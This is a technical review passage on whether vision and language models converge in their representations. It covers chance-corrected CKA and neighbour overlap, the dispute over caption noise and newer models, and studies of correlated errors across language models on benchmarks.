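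Choosing the best-scoring pair of layers does little to inflate neighbour overlap. In Huh and colleagues' experiment, chance scores average 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The best of 960 independent comparisons would score about 0.013 by chance, far below the 0.16 they found. Adjacent layers are similar, so the comparisons aren't independent and the actual inflation should be even smaller.

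CKA is more vulnerable because its chance level differs between layers. Searching over layers favours those with many effective dimensions, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the maximum CKA between two unrelated models was higher with 128 layers than with two layers.

### The shuffling correction

The correction compares each score with the scores that the same two models get when their inputs don't match. For images and captions, it works as follows:

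1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one. Using the same shuffle for all layers, recompute the scores and keep the highest again.
3. Repeat the second step 200 to 500 times. The results form the null distribution, which shows what scores occur by chance.
4. Combine the real score with the shuffled ones and find the 95th percentile, *τ*.
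5. Rescale the real score *s*:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

A score no higher than *τ* becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. In the table above, *τ* would be very close to the score of the unrelated models. The corrected value for 256 dimensions is then (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.25. The other two rows also give 0.25, so the correction recovers the true similarity at all three widths.

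The shuffling correction removes only agreement that arises by chance. If two models have learned the same false association between wolves and snow, shuffling the inputs destroys the resulting agreement along with agreement from shared knowledge. Neither is therefore treated as chance, and the corrected score counts both without distinguishing them.

### What remains after the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

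| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures are global, meaning they depend on distant inputs as well as close ones. Unbiased CKA uses a formula whose chance level is zero, and Procrustes measures how well one set of vectors fits another after rotation. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The trend in the global measures mostly disappeared, while neighbour overlap was almost unaffected. A comparison of video and language models gave a similar result.

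Global alignment persisted, and all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. But the increase with ability mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA.

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. They add that the distances between neighbours don't converge either, because a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs fell to about zero after correction.

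This last claim has weak support. The strictest version gives two inputs at distance *δ* a similarity of exp(−*δ*²/0.02). Two vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9 are very close, yet their similarity is only about 0.00005. Almost every pair therefore counts as completely dissimilar, which leaves hardly anything to compare. Alignment reappeared with a less strict setting.

### Do wider models separate attributes better?

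Bangachev and colleagues object that representations in real models are highly structured, so intuitions from random numbers may not apply to them. In their theory, greater width has a genuine benefit because it leaves more room for nearly perpendicular attribute directions, which interfere less with each other.

Bangachev and colleagues draw their evidence from the attribute dictionaries of their 30 representations, which have widths from 512 to 3,072. The overlap between dictionary directions, measured as the average absolute inner product, fell as width increased on three image collections and with several autoencoder settings, but the overlap between raw representations did not. They take this as evidence against the idea that wide models look alike only because all their representations are nearly perpendicular.

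A rough calculation suggests the benefit could be large enough to matter. If the directions are random and each object has 32 equally weighted attributes, interference typically changes the similarity of two objects by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions and 0.018 for 3,072. One shared attribute adds about 0.031, so going from 512 to 3,072 dimensions would reduce interference from the equivalent of 1.4 shared attributes to 0.6.

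However, the measured overlap is weak evidence about learning, because random directions also become closer to perpendicular as dimensions are added. By the same calculation, their average absolute inner product is 0.035 at 512 dimensions and 0.014 at 3,072. A dictionary extracted from meaningless vectors might therefore show the same trend. Comparing the dictionaries with such a baseline would show whether wider models separate attributes better than geometry alone would explain.

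The result for raw representations doesn't rule out inflation either. Raw vectors often share a large mean, which keeps their inner products high at any width. CKA subtracts that mean, and its chance level depends on how the remaining variation is spread. The correction shuffles the actual models' representations rather than assuming random numbers. Width could both inflate the scores and make models more alike, but a real gain in global similarity should remain after the correction.

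### When the correction itself removes a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the global trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the maximum score over all layers. The shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the two models agree most.

They tested this with 17 vision models and four families of language models, again on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, then averaged the correlations over the vision models. A value of 1 means CKA rose with every increase in size.

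| Language models | Best layers, uncorrected | Best layers, corrected | Middle layers, corrected | Last layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Corrected CKA rose with model size in all four families when the layers were fixed in advance, but only in Pythia when the best layers were used. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer, and the correction changed its trends by at most 0.06.

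BLOOMZ shows how this can happen. From the smallest to the largest model, the highest CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384, while *τ* rose from 0.135 to 0.184. Subtracting *τ* from the highest CKA leaves 0.20 for both models. But the highest chance level was in the first two layers for all but one of the five sizes, whereas the highest real scores usually came from the end of the network. In the layers that produced those scores, the chance level stayed between 0.107 and 0.121. When Shi and colleagues subtracted that level instead, the trend was 0.76.

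A mismatch between layers doesn't seem to fully explain why LLaMA-1 lost the trend, since its highest chance levels and highest real scores were both in late layers. Subtracting the chance level of the best-scoring layers still gave a trend of −0.91. Correcting every pair of layers before choosing the best gave −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would stay positive. Whether global alignment rises depends on whether one compares the best layers or layers at a fixed depth.

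The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend in the fixed-layer results. These results also depend on how researchers prepare the representations, so the local trend, measured by neighbour overlap, is not always robust. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues skipped the cut-off for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the CKA trend fell from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap fell from 0.84 to −0.92.

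The two papers also differ on how much the correction changes unbiased CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that its average under random pairing is zero, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so the correction should change it very little. In their experiments, its trends moved by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues report a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. The papers use different sets of models and different kinds of correlation, but neither difference obviously explains so large a drop.

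Another proposed sign of global convergence is agreement between minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap mostly measures local agreement. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would predict, but they showed no clear trend with model size.

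Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results give good reason not to treat the absence of a CKA trend as settled, but they are too mixed to establish that there is one.

### What a local trend would mean for the noise explanation

If stronger models simply had less independent error, both local and global measures of agreement should rise. Both do in Umar and Laio's linear networks with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. Going from two to five samples per dimension raises the neighbour score, and it raises CKA, which here is the squared correlation between the students, from 0.69 to 0.91.

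The word-frequency experiment by Bangachev and colleagues fits this prediction, because agreement was higher for common words under both unbiased CKA and neighbour overlap. Width and depth can't explain that trend, since they stayed the same within each pair of models. The fixed-layer results of Shi and colleagues also fit the prediction, and if they hold up, there may be no purely local trend to explain.

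If the trend is purely local, falling error can't be the whole explanation, because something must keep the global scores down as the error shrinks. Bangachev and colleagues suggest differences in attribute weights, dictionaries and noise. If one model gives the attribute "animal" twice as much weight as another does, the distance from a cat to a truck changes relative to the distance from a cat to a dog. But the cat's similarity to the dog and to the wolf rises by about the same amount, so the dog and the wolf stay in the same order.

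The next table adds such differences to the earlier formula for independent error. Agreement is the signal variance divided by the total variance. The numbers are invented, and the weights are assumed, as an idealisation, not to affect the order of close neighbours.

| Inputs compared | Signal | Weight differences | Independent error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, weak models | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
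| All pairs, strong models | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Close pairs, weak models | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Close pairs, strong models | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

The error falls by the same amount in both cases, but agreement rises sharply only for close pairs. This works only if the weight differences persist as models improve. That is plausible for vision and language models, whose objectives and types of data differ at any size, but less plausible for language models that train on increasingly similar text.

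Gröger and colleagues mention another possibility, that models put neighbours in the same order but use different scales of distance. For example, one model might stretch long distances more than another. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting curves that convert the distances in a vision model into those in a language model. After allowing for a constant factor and shift, the best increasing curve explained only another 0.04% of the discrepancy in the middle layers and 0.12% in the last layers. Such stretching therefore can't account for much of the global disagreement. Differences in attribute weights remain a possible explanation because they affect some pairs of inputs more than others, even when the pairs start out equally far apart.

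## Noisy test captions and the dispute over newer language models

The shuffling correction removes chance agreement, but it can't recover agreement that poor test inputs hide. Most of the evidence on vision and language models comes from photographs with one caption each, and any detail the caption omits acts as test noise and lowers the score.

This test noise can distort comparisons between models by lowering some scores proportionally more than others, because language models differ in how much a caption's wording affects their vectors. For example, "A man boards a bus" and "Passenger getting on public transport" could describe the same picture. If a model gives them very different vectors, its alignment with a vision model will be low for any single caption, even if its average vector over many captions fits the vision model well.

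In the invented numbers below, caption noise multiplies each model's alignment by the share in the fourth column.

| Case | Language model | Alignment without caption noise | Share that remains | Measured alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trend | weaker | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hidden trend | stronger | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Imitated trend | weaker | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Imitated trend | stronger | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

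Caption noise hides a real improvement if the stronger model is more sensitive to wording than the weaker one, and makes the stronger model seem improved when it isn't if it is less sensitive.

Very short captions can also hide a trend because they lack details that a stronger model could use. Koepke and colleagues found that the most common caption in a large English-language set of Wikipedia images was "coat of arms", which appeared 2,716 times. No language model can tell from this caption which coat of arms the image shows.

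### Longer captions and more captions

Huh and colleagues tested the effect of caption length in their 2024 paper. They used a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to summarise unusually long descriptions of photographs at several lengths. Alignment, averaged over all their vision and language models, rose with caption length. They had expected this, because two models can only agree on information that both inputs contain. The photographs and models stayed the same, so the captions alone caused the rise. But an average over all models doesn't show whether better captions help strong language models more than weak ones.

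Adding more short captions also helps, as He, Trott and Khosla found in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025). They used 1,000 photographs with five human-written captions each, averaged a language model's vectors over the captions of each photograph, and measured how well a linear formula could predict one model's vectors from the other's. Alignment rose with every caption they added. They then had another AI model paraphrase the human captions, and alignment continued to rise up to about ten captions. Paraphrases should add little new information about a photograph, so the later gains probably came from averaging out differences in wording. Averaging didn't help when they randomly reassigned the captions to other photographs, so it doesn't raise scores by itself.

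### Why scores fall in larger test sets

In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues challenged the Wikipedia experiment. They kept its 1,024 images and captions but, after removing duplicates, searched for their nearest neighbours in much larger collections of up to 15 million captioned images from the web. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and that of the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

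They illustrate the reason with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the same other car because there are few to choose from. Among millions of images, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption that names the same make, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1%. When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% in every collection, the score stayed stable. In a collection of one million images, the trend with language model skill disappeared when they counted ten neighbours and reappeared when they counted 10,000, which is again 1%. They conclude that the original experiment measured agreement on broad categories, and that vision and language models don't agree on finer distinctions.

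However, the scores would also fall if the models agreed equally well on broad and fine distinctions. One rough check is to assume that the two models' similarity scores between an image and all the others follow a normal distribution, with the same correlation between the models at every distance. A correlation of 0.51 reproduces the original score for ten neighbours, and the other predictions follow from that value.

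| Neighbours | Collection | Measured overlap | Overlap if the correlation is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 15 million | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 15 million | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The overlap falls because a larger collection has many more candidates with nearly the same similarity, so a small difference between the models can change which ten are closest. It is much easier for the models to agree on the closest 1%, and that overlap would not change at all under this assumption. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the models agree only on categories. It does show that the same amount of noise, from any source, lowers neighbour overlap more in a larger collection.

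As a control, Koepke and colleagues compared models with the same type of input. On up to one million Wikipedia images, the overlap for the single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two language models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two vision models, so the measure doesn't fall sharply for every pair of models. But the two language models process the same caption, including its omissions and odd wording, so caption noise affects both similarly and can even make them look more alike.

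Across 120 pairs of language models, Kutlu measured a median CKA of 0.574 when both models processed the same caption of each image, and only 0.193 when they processed different captions. The control therefore removes most of the caption noise as well as the difference between images and text, so it can't show which of the two causes the collapse.

Koepke and colleagues tested the captions more directly by replacing those of the million Wikipedia images with AI-written descriptions averaging 478 words. Overlap was higher with these descriptions but still fell as the collection grew. On another set of images, the benefit of longer captions levelled off at 100 to 250 words, and alignment between vision and language models remained well below that between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions can therefore explain only part of the gap.

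The evidence on categories is also mixed. In the first version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with very long captions and a collection with 49 pictures of each class. DINOv2's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class in 46.1% of cases and OpenLLaMA's in 58.0%, but the two models chose the same picture in only about 11%. Koepke and colleagues took this as a sign that the models organise each class differently. However, two models that always chose the same class but picked among its 49 pictures at random would choose the same picture only 2% of the time. The models must therefore agree on a fair amount of detail within classes.

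Koepke et al. also tested images with several captions. When they went from one caption per image to eleven, the overlap between the language and vision models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.110 to 0.008, probably because a caption's ten nearest neighbours are now often the ten other captions of the same image, while the vision model's neighbours are still other images. CKA on the same data stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, and Koepke et al. regard the fall in overlap as a limitation of the overlap measure. He et al. got the opposite result because they averaged each image's captions instead of treating them as separate items.

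### Do newer language models still follow the trend?

Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 Wikipedia images and tested 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a straight line to the older models, predicting alignment with DINOv2 from a benchmark score, and checked how well the line predicted the alignment of the newer models. They measured this with

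$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is a newer model's alignment, *â<sub>i</sub>* is the line's prediction and *ā* is the newer models' average. As in the redshift comparison, a negative value means that predicting the average every time would have been more accurate.

| Benchmark | What it tests | *R*² for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.49 |
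| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | −1.75 |

The two positive values are not very robust. When Koepke and colleagues split newer models into those with only basic training and those trained further, for example to follow instructions, *R*² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks.

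In April, they wrote that the trend "does not hold for newer models" and reported values between −8.6 and −3.7 for the last four benchmarks in the table. The revised paper has the smaller values shown here and describes the trend as levelling off.

*R*² can be negative even if alignment is still rising with skill. Suppose the newer models' alignment rises exactly as the line predicts but is always 0.02 lower, and varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then *R*² is 1 − 0.02²/0.01², or −3, although skill and alignment are perfectly correlated. The test shows that the old line predicts newer models' alignment poorly, which could also happen if alignment is still rising with skill but more slowly. Plots of the results do suggest a plateau, with the strongest models no better aligned than somewhat weaker ones.

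All these results use the original Wikipedia captions. Koepke and colleagues themselves call the problem with these captions "noise in the observation, not in the models". Even two language models from different families agreed less on the original captions than on AI-written descriptions of the same images.

### The reply with better captions

Herbst and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the trend persists when the captions are clean and informative. They measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the vision model DINOv3 and 21 language models, from older ones such as BLOOMZ to newer ones such as Qwen3. They used 1,024 images at a time from three datasets. WIT is the Wikipedia set. CC3M contains web images, which in this study had short AI-written captions, and DOCCI contains photographs with long, detailed descriptions written by people. Herbst and colleagues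 also had a language model shorten the DOCCI descriptions, aiming for a tenth of their length.

The table gives the correlation between the models' MMLU scores and their alignment. The 95% intervals come from the standard formula for 21 independent models.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WIT, short | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| CC3M, short and AI-written | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |
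| DOCCI, detailed | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |

On DOCCI, alignment also correlated with ARC scores (0.73), but not significantly with GSM8K scores. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC test knowledge about the world, some of which is visible in pictures, whereas GSM8K mostly tests calculation.

Twenty-one models are enough to show a positive correlation on DOCCI but hardly enough to show that it is stronger than on WIT. The intervals overlap widely, but checking for overlap is too strict a test because the same models appear in every row. A standard test for correlations that share a variable accounts for this. It finds the difference between 0.66 and 0.46 significant at the 5% level only if the models' alignment scores on the two datasets have a correlation of at least about 0.86. For the difference between 0.66 and 0.26, a correlation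 of about 0.47 would be enough. Herbst and colleagues don't report these correlations. The models also come from only six families, so they provide less information than 21 independent models would.

The datasets differ in their images as well as their captions. Wikipedia has many maps, portraits and coats of arms, and vision and language models may agree less on these than on everyday photographs, regardless of the captions. Repeating the test on newer models with detailed captions for the same Wikipedia images would separate the effect of the captions from that of the images. Koepke and colleagues already have such captions, but they tested the trend with the original ones.

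The shortened DOCCI captions avoid this problem because the images stay the same. The correlation fell only from 0.66 to 0.59, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the weaker results on WIT and CC3M. But the captions were not always as short as intended. The one example that Herbst and colleagues print has 35 words, down from 177 in the original. It still mentions the teddy bear, its hat and bow, the dresser, a paddle and a game, which is much more than "coat of arms" conveys.

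The two papers also answer different questions. Koepke and colleagues ask whether a trend among older models continues among newer ones. Herbst and colleagues calculate one correlation across both groups, which can be high even if the trend has stopped. For example, if alignment rose steadily over the lower half of the range of MMLU scores and stayed flat over the upper half, the correlation would still be 0.89. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with a plateau among the strongest models. Herbst and colleagues also describe their findings on WIT and CC3M as consistent with those of Koepke and colleagues.

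### Separating caption noise from alignment

Kutlu, also in November 2026, developed a way to measure caption noise and correct for it. The method needs several captions per image. A language model's vector for one caption is the sum of its average vector for the scene, taken over all the captions people might write, and a deviation specific to that caption. Measured CKA then splits into three factors:

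$$\text{CKA}_{\text{measured}} = \text{CKA}^{*} \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}$$

CKA\* is the corrected alignment, which compares the two models' average vectors for each scene. The factors *A* are the reliabilities of the two types of input. If one averages *r* captions per scene, the reliability of the text is

$$A_{\text{text}}(r) = \frac{\lVert B \rVert_F}{\lVert B + W/r \rVert_F}$$

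where *B* is the covariance of the average vectors across scenes and *W* is the covariance of the deviations.

The split follows from the definition of CKA. The numerator depends on how the two models' vectors vary together. If the deviations between captions are unrelated to those between views of the scene, they don't change the numerator on average. But they add to the variation of the text vectors, which increases the denominator and lowers the score. Spearman described the same attenuation for correlations.

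To estimate *B*, Kutlu compares a model's vectors for two captions of the same scene. The two captions deviate independently, so any variation their vectors share across scenes must come from the scenes themselves. The variation of single captions gives *B* + *W*.

For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Kutlu found that a single caption of a COCO photograph has a reliability of 0.606. If the model's vectors were single numbers, *B* = 1 and *W* = 0.65 would give this value, since 1/1.65 = 0.606. Each photograph is a single fixed file, so the reliability of the image is 1. The corrected alignment is 0.672, and the measured alignment is 0.672 × 0.606 = 0.407.

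With five captions, *W*/*r* falls to 0.13 and the reliability rises to 0.885, which predicts an alignment of 0.595, compared with the measured 0.618. The simple calculation is too low because real vectors have many dimensions, and captions differ partly in directions in which scenes hardly vary, such as sentence structure. Kutlu proves that the single-number version, the Spearman–Brown formula, never overestimates the benefit of averaging and usually underestimates it.

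Kutlu specified the tests of the method in advance. On MSR-VTT, a set of video clips with about 20 captions each, estimates from two captions predicted the alignment for 6, 12 and 18 captions with an average error of at most 0.004. On COCO, the average errors were at most 0.014, but the method failed the test because the uncertainty was too large, so the corrected values for COCO are less certain.

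### How the correction changes comparisons between models

Kutlu applied the method to 16 language models and the largest version of DINOv2, using 3,200 COCO images and 5,000 MSR-VTT clips. The table shows six of the models.

| Language model | COCO, one caption | Text reliability | COCO, corrected | MSR-VTT, one caption | Text reliability | MSR-VTT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
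| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.399 | 0.548 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.110 | 0.234 | 0.469 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.137 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

With one caption, MiniLM-L6 was the best-aligned model on both datasets, despite having only 22 million parameters. Its developers trained it to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so its vectors depend less on wording. After the correction, it fell behind all five Pythia models on MSR-VTT and slightly behind them on COCO.

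In the Pythia family, caption noise made larger models look less aligned. From the smallest to the largest model, measured alignment fell by 7% on COCO and 13% on MSR-VTT. Text reliability fell by 9% and 12% respectively, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. Corrected alignment rose by 3% on COCO and stayed almost the same on MSR-VTT.

In the BLOOM family, measured alignment on COCO rose with model size, but Kutlu attributes about two thirds of the rise to better reliability, meaning less noise. The rise also depends on the smallest of the five models. The smallest of the other four had the highest measured alignment in that group, at 0.237.

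The correction has weaknesses. In one early layer of Pythia-160M, it raised the measured alignment from 0.004 to 0.919. Different captions of the same image had so little in common in that layer that the correction amounted to dividing by almost zero, and Kutlu advises against interpreting such values. The choice of layer also affects the results. On a separate set of images, the corrected alignment of BLOOM-7B1 was 0.556 in the last layer, which Kutlu used, and 0.650 four layers earlier.

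The correction also counts captioners' shared habits as part of the scene. If everyone mentions the dog and nobody mentions the wallpaper, averaging more captions won't reveal the wallpaper. The corrected score therefore compares the vision model with what people typically write about an image, not with everything in it.

Kutlu's results don't settle whether newer language models still follow the trend. The largest of the 16 models has about seven billion parameters, and the correction applies to CKA, whereas the dispute is mainly about neighbour overlap. Caption noise also affects neighbour overlap. For Pythia-6.9B, averaging five captions raised the overlap from 0.118 to 0.211 on COCO, and averaging 20 raised it from 0.038 to 0.154 on MSR-VTT. Repeating the averaging for the models that Koepke and colleagues tested would show whether the plateau in their results comes from the captions.

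### What this means for claims about training noise

A low score between a vision model and a language model is poor evidence of errors from training. For Pythia-6.9B, using a single caption lowered CKA by 39% on COCO and by about 65% on MSR-VTT, and neither drop was related to the quality of the model's training data. A change in the score from one model to the next is also hard to interpret unless researchers measure how reliably each model represents the captions.

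The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so they differ in size but not in the noise in their data. If larger networks learned much more accurate representations from the same data, their corrected alignment with a good vision model should have risen clearly, but it changed by at most 3% while the number of parameters grew more than 40-fold. This is evidence against a large effect of size, at least for CKA in the last layer, but it leaves open whether cleaner data would help.

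The correction may also remove some of the training error that the noise explanation invokes. Suppose a model has a poor representation of "quokka" because the word was rare in its training data. It will misplace a caption that mentions a quokka but not one that mentions a small marsupial. Kutlu's method counts the difference between the two captions' vectors as caption noise, although better training data would have reduced it. A study of cleaner training data should therefore report measured alignment, reliability and corrected alignment, since an improvement could appear in either of the last two.

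Caption noise is much less of a problem for the evidence from word frequency and from pairs of image networks. In those experiments, both models process the same word or picture, so any disagreement can't be the result of one model receiving a vaguer description.

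## Agreement in answers and in mistakes

Alignment scores don't distinguish shared knowledge from shared error. Researchers can separate the two by checking models' answers against a key and looking at the questions that two models both get wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor measure because it rises with accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions correctly, so they agree on at least that many. The minimum is 25% for two such models that are each right half the time.

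Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{m-1}\right)}$$

The observed agreement *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the chance, averaged over all questions, that the models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. The expected agreement *c*<sub>exp</sub> uses the average probability *p̄* that each model gives to the right option, and is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the other *m* − 1 options. The bar over the last factor means an average over questions. Independent models would score 0. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options per question,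 *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.813, so agreement on 85% of questions gives a score of only 0.20.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 language models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects and mostly offers ten answer options per question, and from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, in all 14 subjects and in most of the reasoning tasks.

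The score also depends on how confident the models are. On questions with ten options, two identical models that always split their probability evenly between the right option and one wrong option score only 0.31. If stronger models are more confident, this could raise their scores. However, Goel and colleagues found a similar trend when they used only each model's top answer.

The researchers also looked for possible causes of the rise in similarity among stronger models. Similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight increase on the hardest. The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The researchers suggest this is because developers use similar data for that training.

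To test the effect of architecture, they compared Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer, with transformers of similar size and accuracy. They concluded that architecture may matter less than training data. But among the instruction-tuned models, Falcon Mamba scored only 0.06 to 0.07 with the Llama and Mistral transformers, while Falcon's own transformer scored 0.16 to 0.17 with them. The comparison included too few models to rule out a sizeable effect of architecture.

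### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models choose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
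| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

All pairs of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than the random rate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Undisclosed connections would make models look as if they had converged independently.

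In a regression, models agreed more when they shared a developer (by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM) or a base architecture (by 8 points, on Hugging Face only). Agreement also varied with accuracy. The coefficients imply the following agreement rates for two models from different developers and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy.

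| Pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 0.448 | 0.737 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.375 | 0.576 |
| Two weak models | 0.394 | 0.519 |

If all models shared the same errors and differed only in their independent ones, the mixed pair's rate would fall between those of the other two pairs. It does on HELM, but on Hugging Face the mixed pair has the lowest rate. Weak models there seem to share some mistakes that strong models don't make, much as narrow image networks resembled each other more than they resembled the widest one.

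The evidence from the two studies partly overlaps, since both use the Hugging Face leaderboard. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair. But such ratings are subjective, so any peculiarity of the human raters would count as an error that all the models share.

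### Tempting options and hard questions

Random choice among the wrong options is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on mistakes. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one, and that more accurate models may prefer them. Suppose every model that misses a question picks the three wrong options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Two models choosing independently would then pick the same option 46% of the time when both are wrong. If stronger models are better at rejecting implausible options, the probabilities might become 80%, 15% and 5%, and agreement would rise to 67%.

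*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning in several languages, provides some evidence for this. Some of its wrong options nearly match the right answer, and others were picked at random. Models chose the near matches more often, and the gap was wider for more capable models. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, there was almost no gap.

A tempting wrong option leads models to make the same mistake, but the cause may be the question rather than the training data. Two models trained on separate, perfectly clean texts could both choose that option.

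Differences in difficulty between questions can raise chance-corrected scores too. Suppose two models correctly answer every question in the easy half of a test and half of the questions in the hard half, where neither model's mistakes depend on the other's. With four options per question, their score is 0.20 instead of 0.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with a model from educational testing that allows for difficulty. The probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

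$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* sets how easy the item is, *a* sets how much ability matters, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each item is one answer option of one question, so the method also allows for tempting options. Once it did, most of the excess agreement shrank considerably, and some of it became slightly negative.

However, this method estimates difficulty from the same models whose agreement it is meant to explain. If every model was trained on the same false claim about quokkas, they will all get a question about it wrong, and the question will be rated as hard. Jo and colleagues show this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated when analysed alone but correlated once other developers' models were added. They conclude that the HELM data isn't enough to determine whether the models share errors beyond what difficulty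 explains. On Hugging Face, models still formed clusters that seemed to follow developer and model family, which is better evidence of shared error.

An outside measure of difficulty avoids this circularity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that 100 people had answered, and treated those on which people disagreed as difficult. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty left an average error correlation of 0.06, against 0.39 in the real data. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap, though some questions may be hard for models but easy for people.

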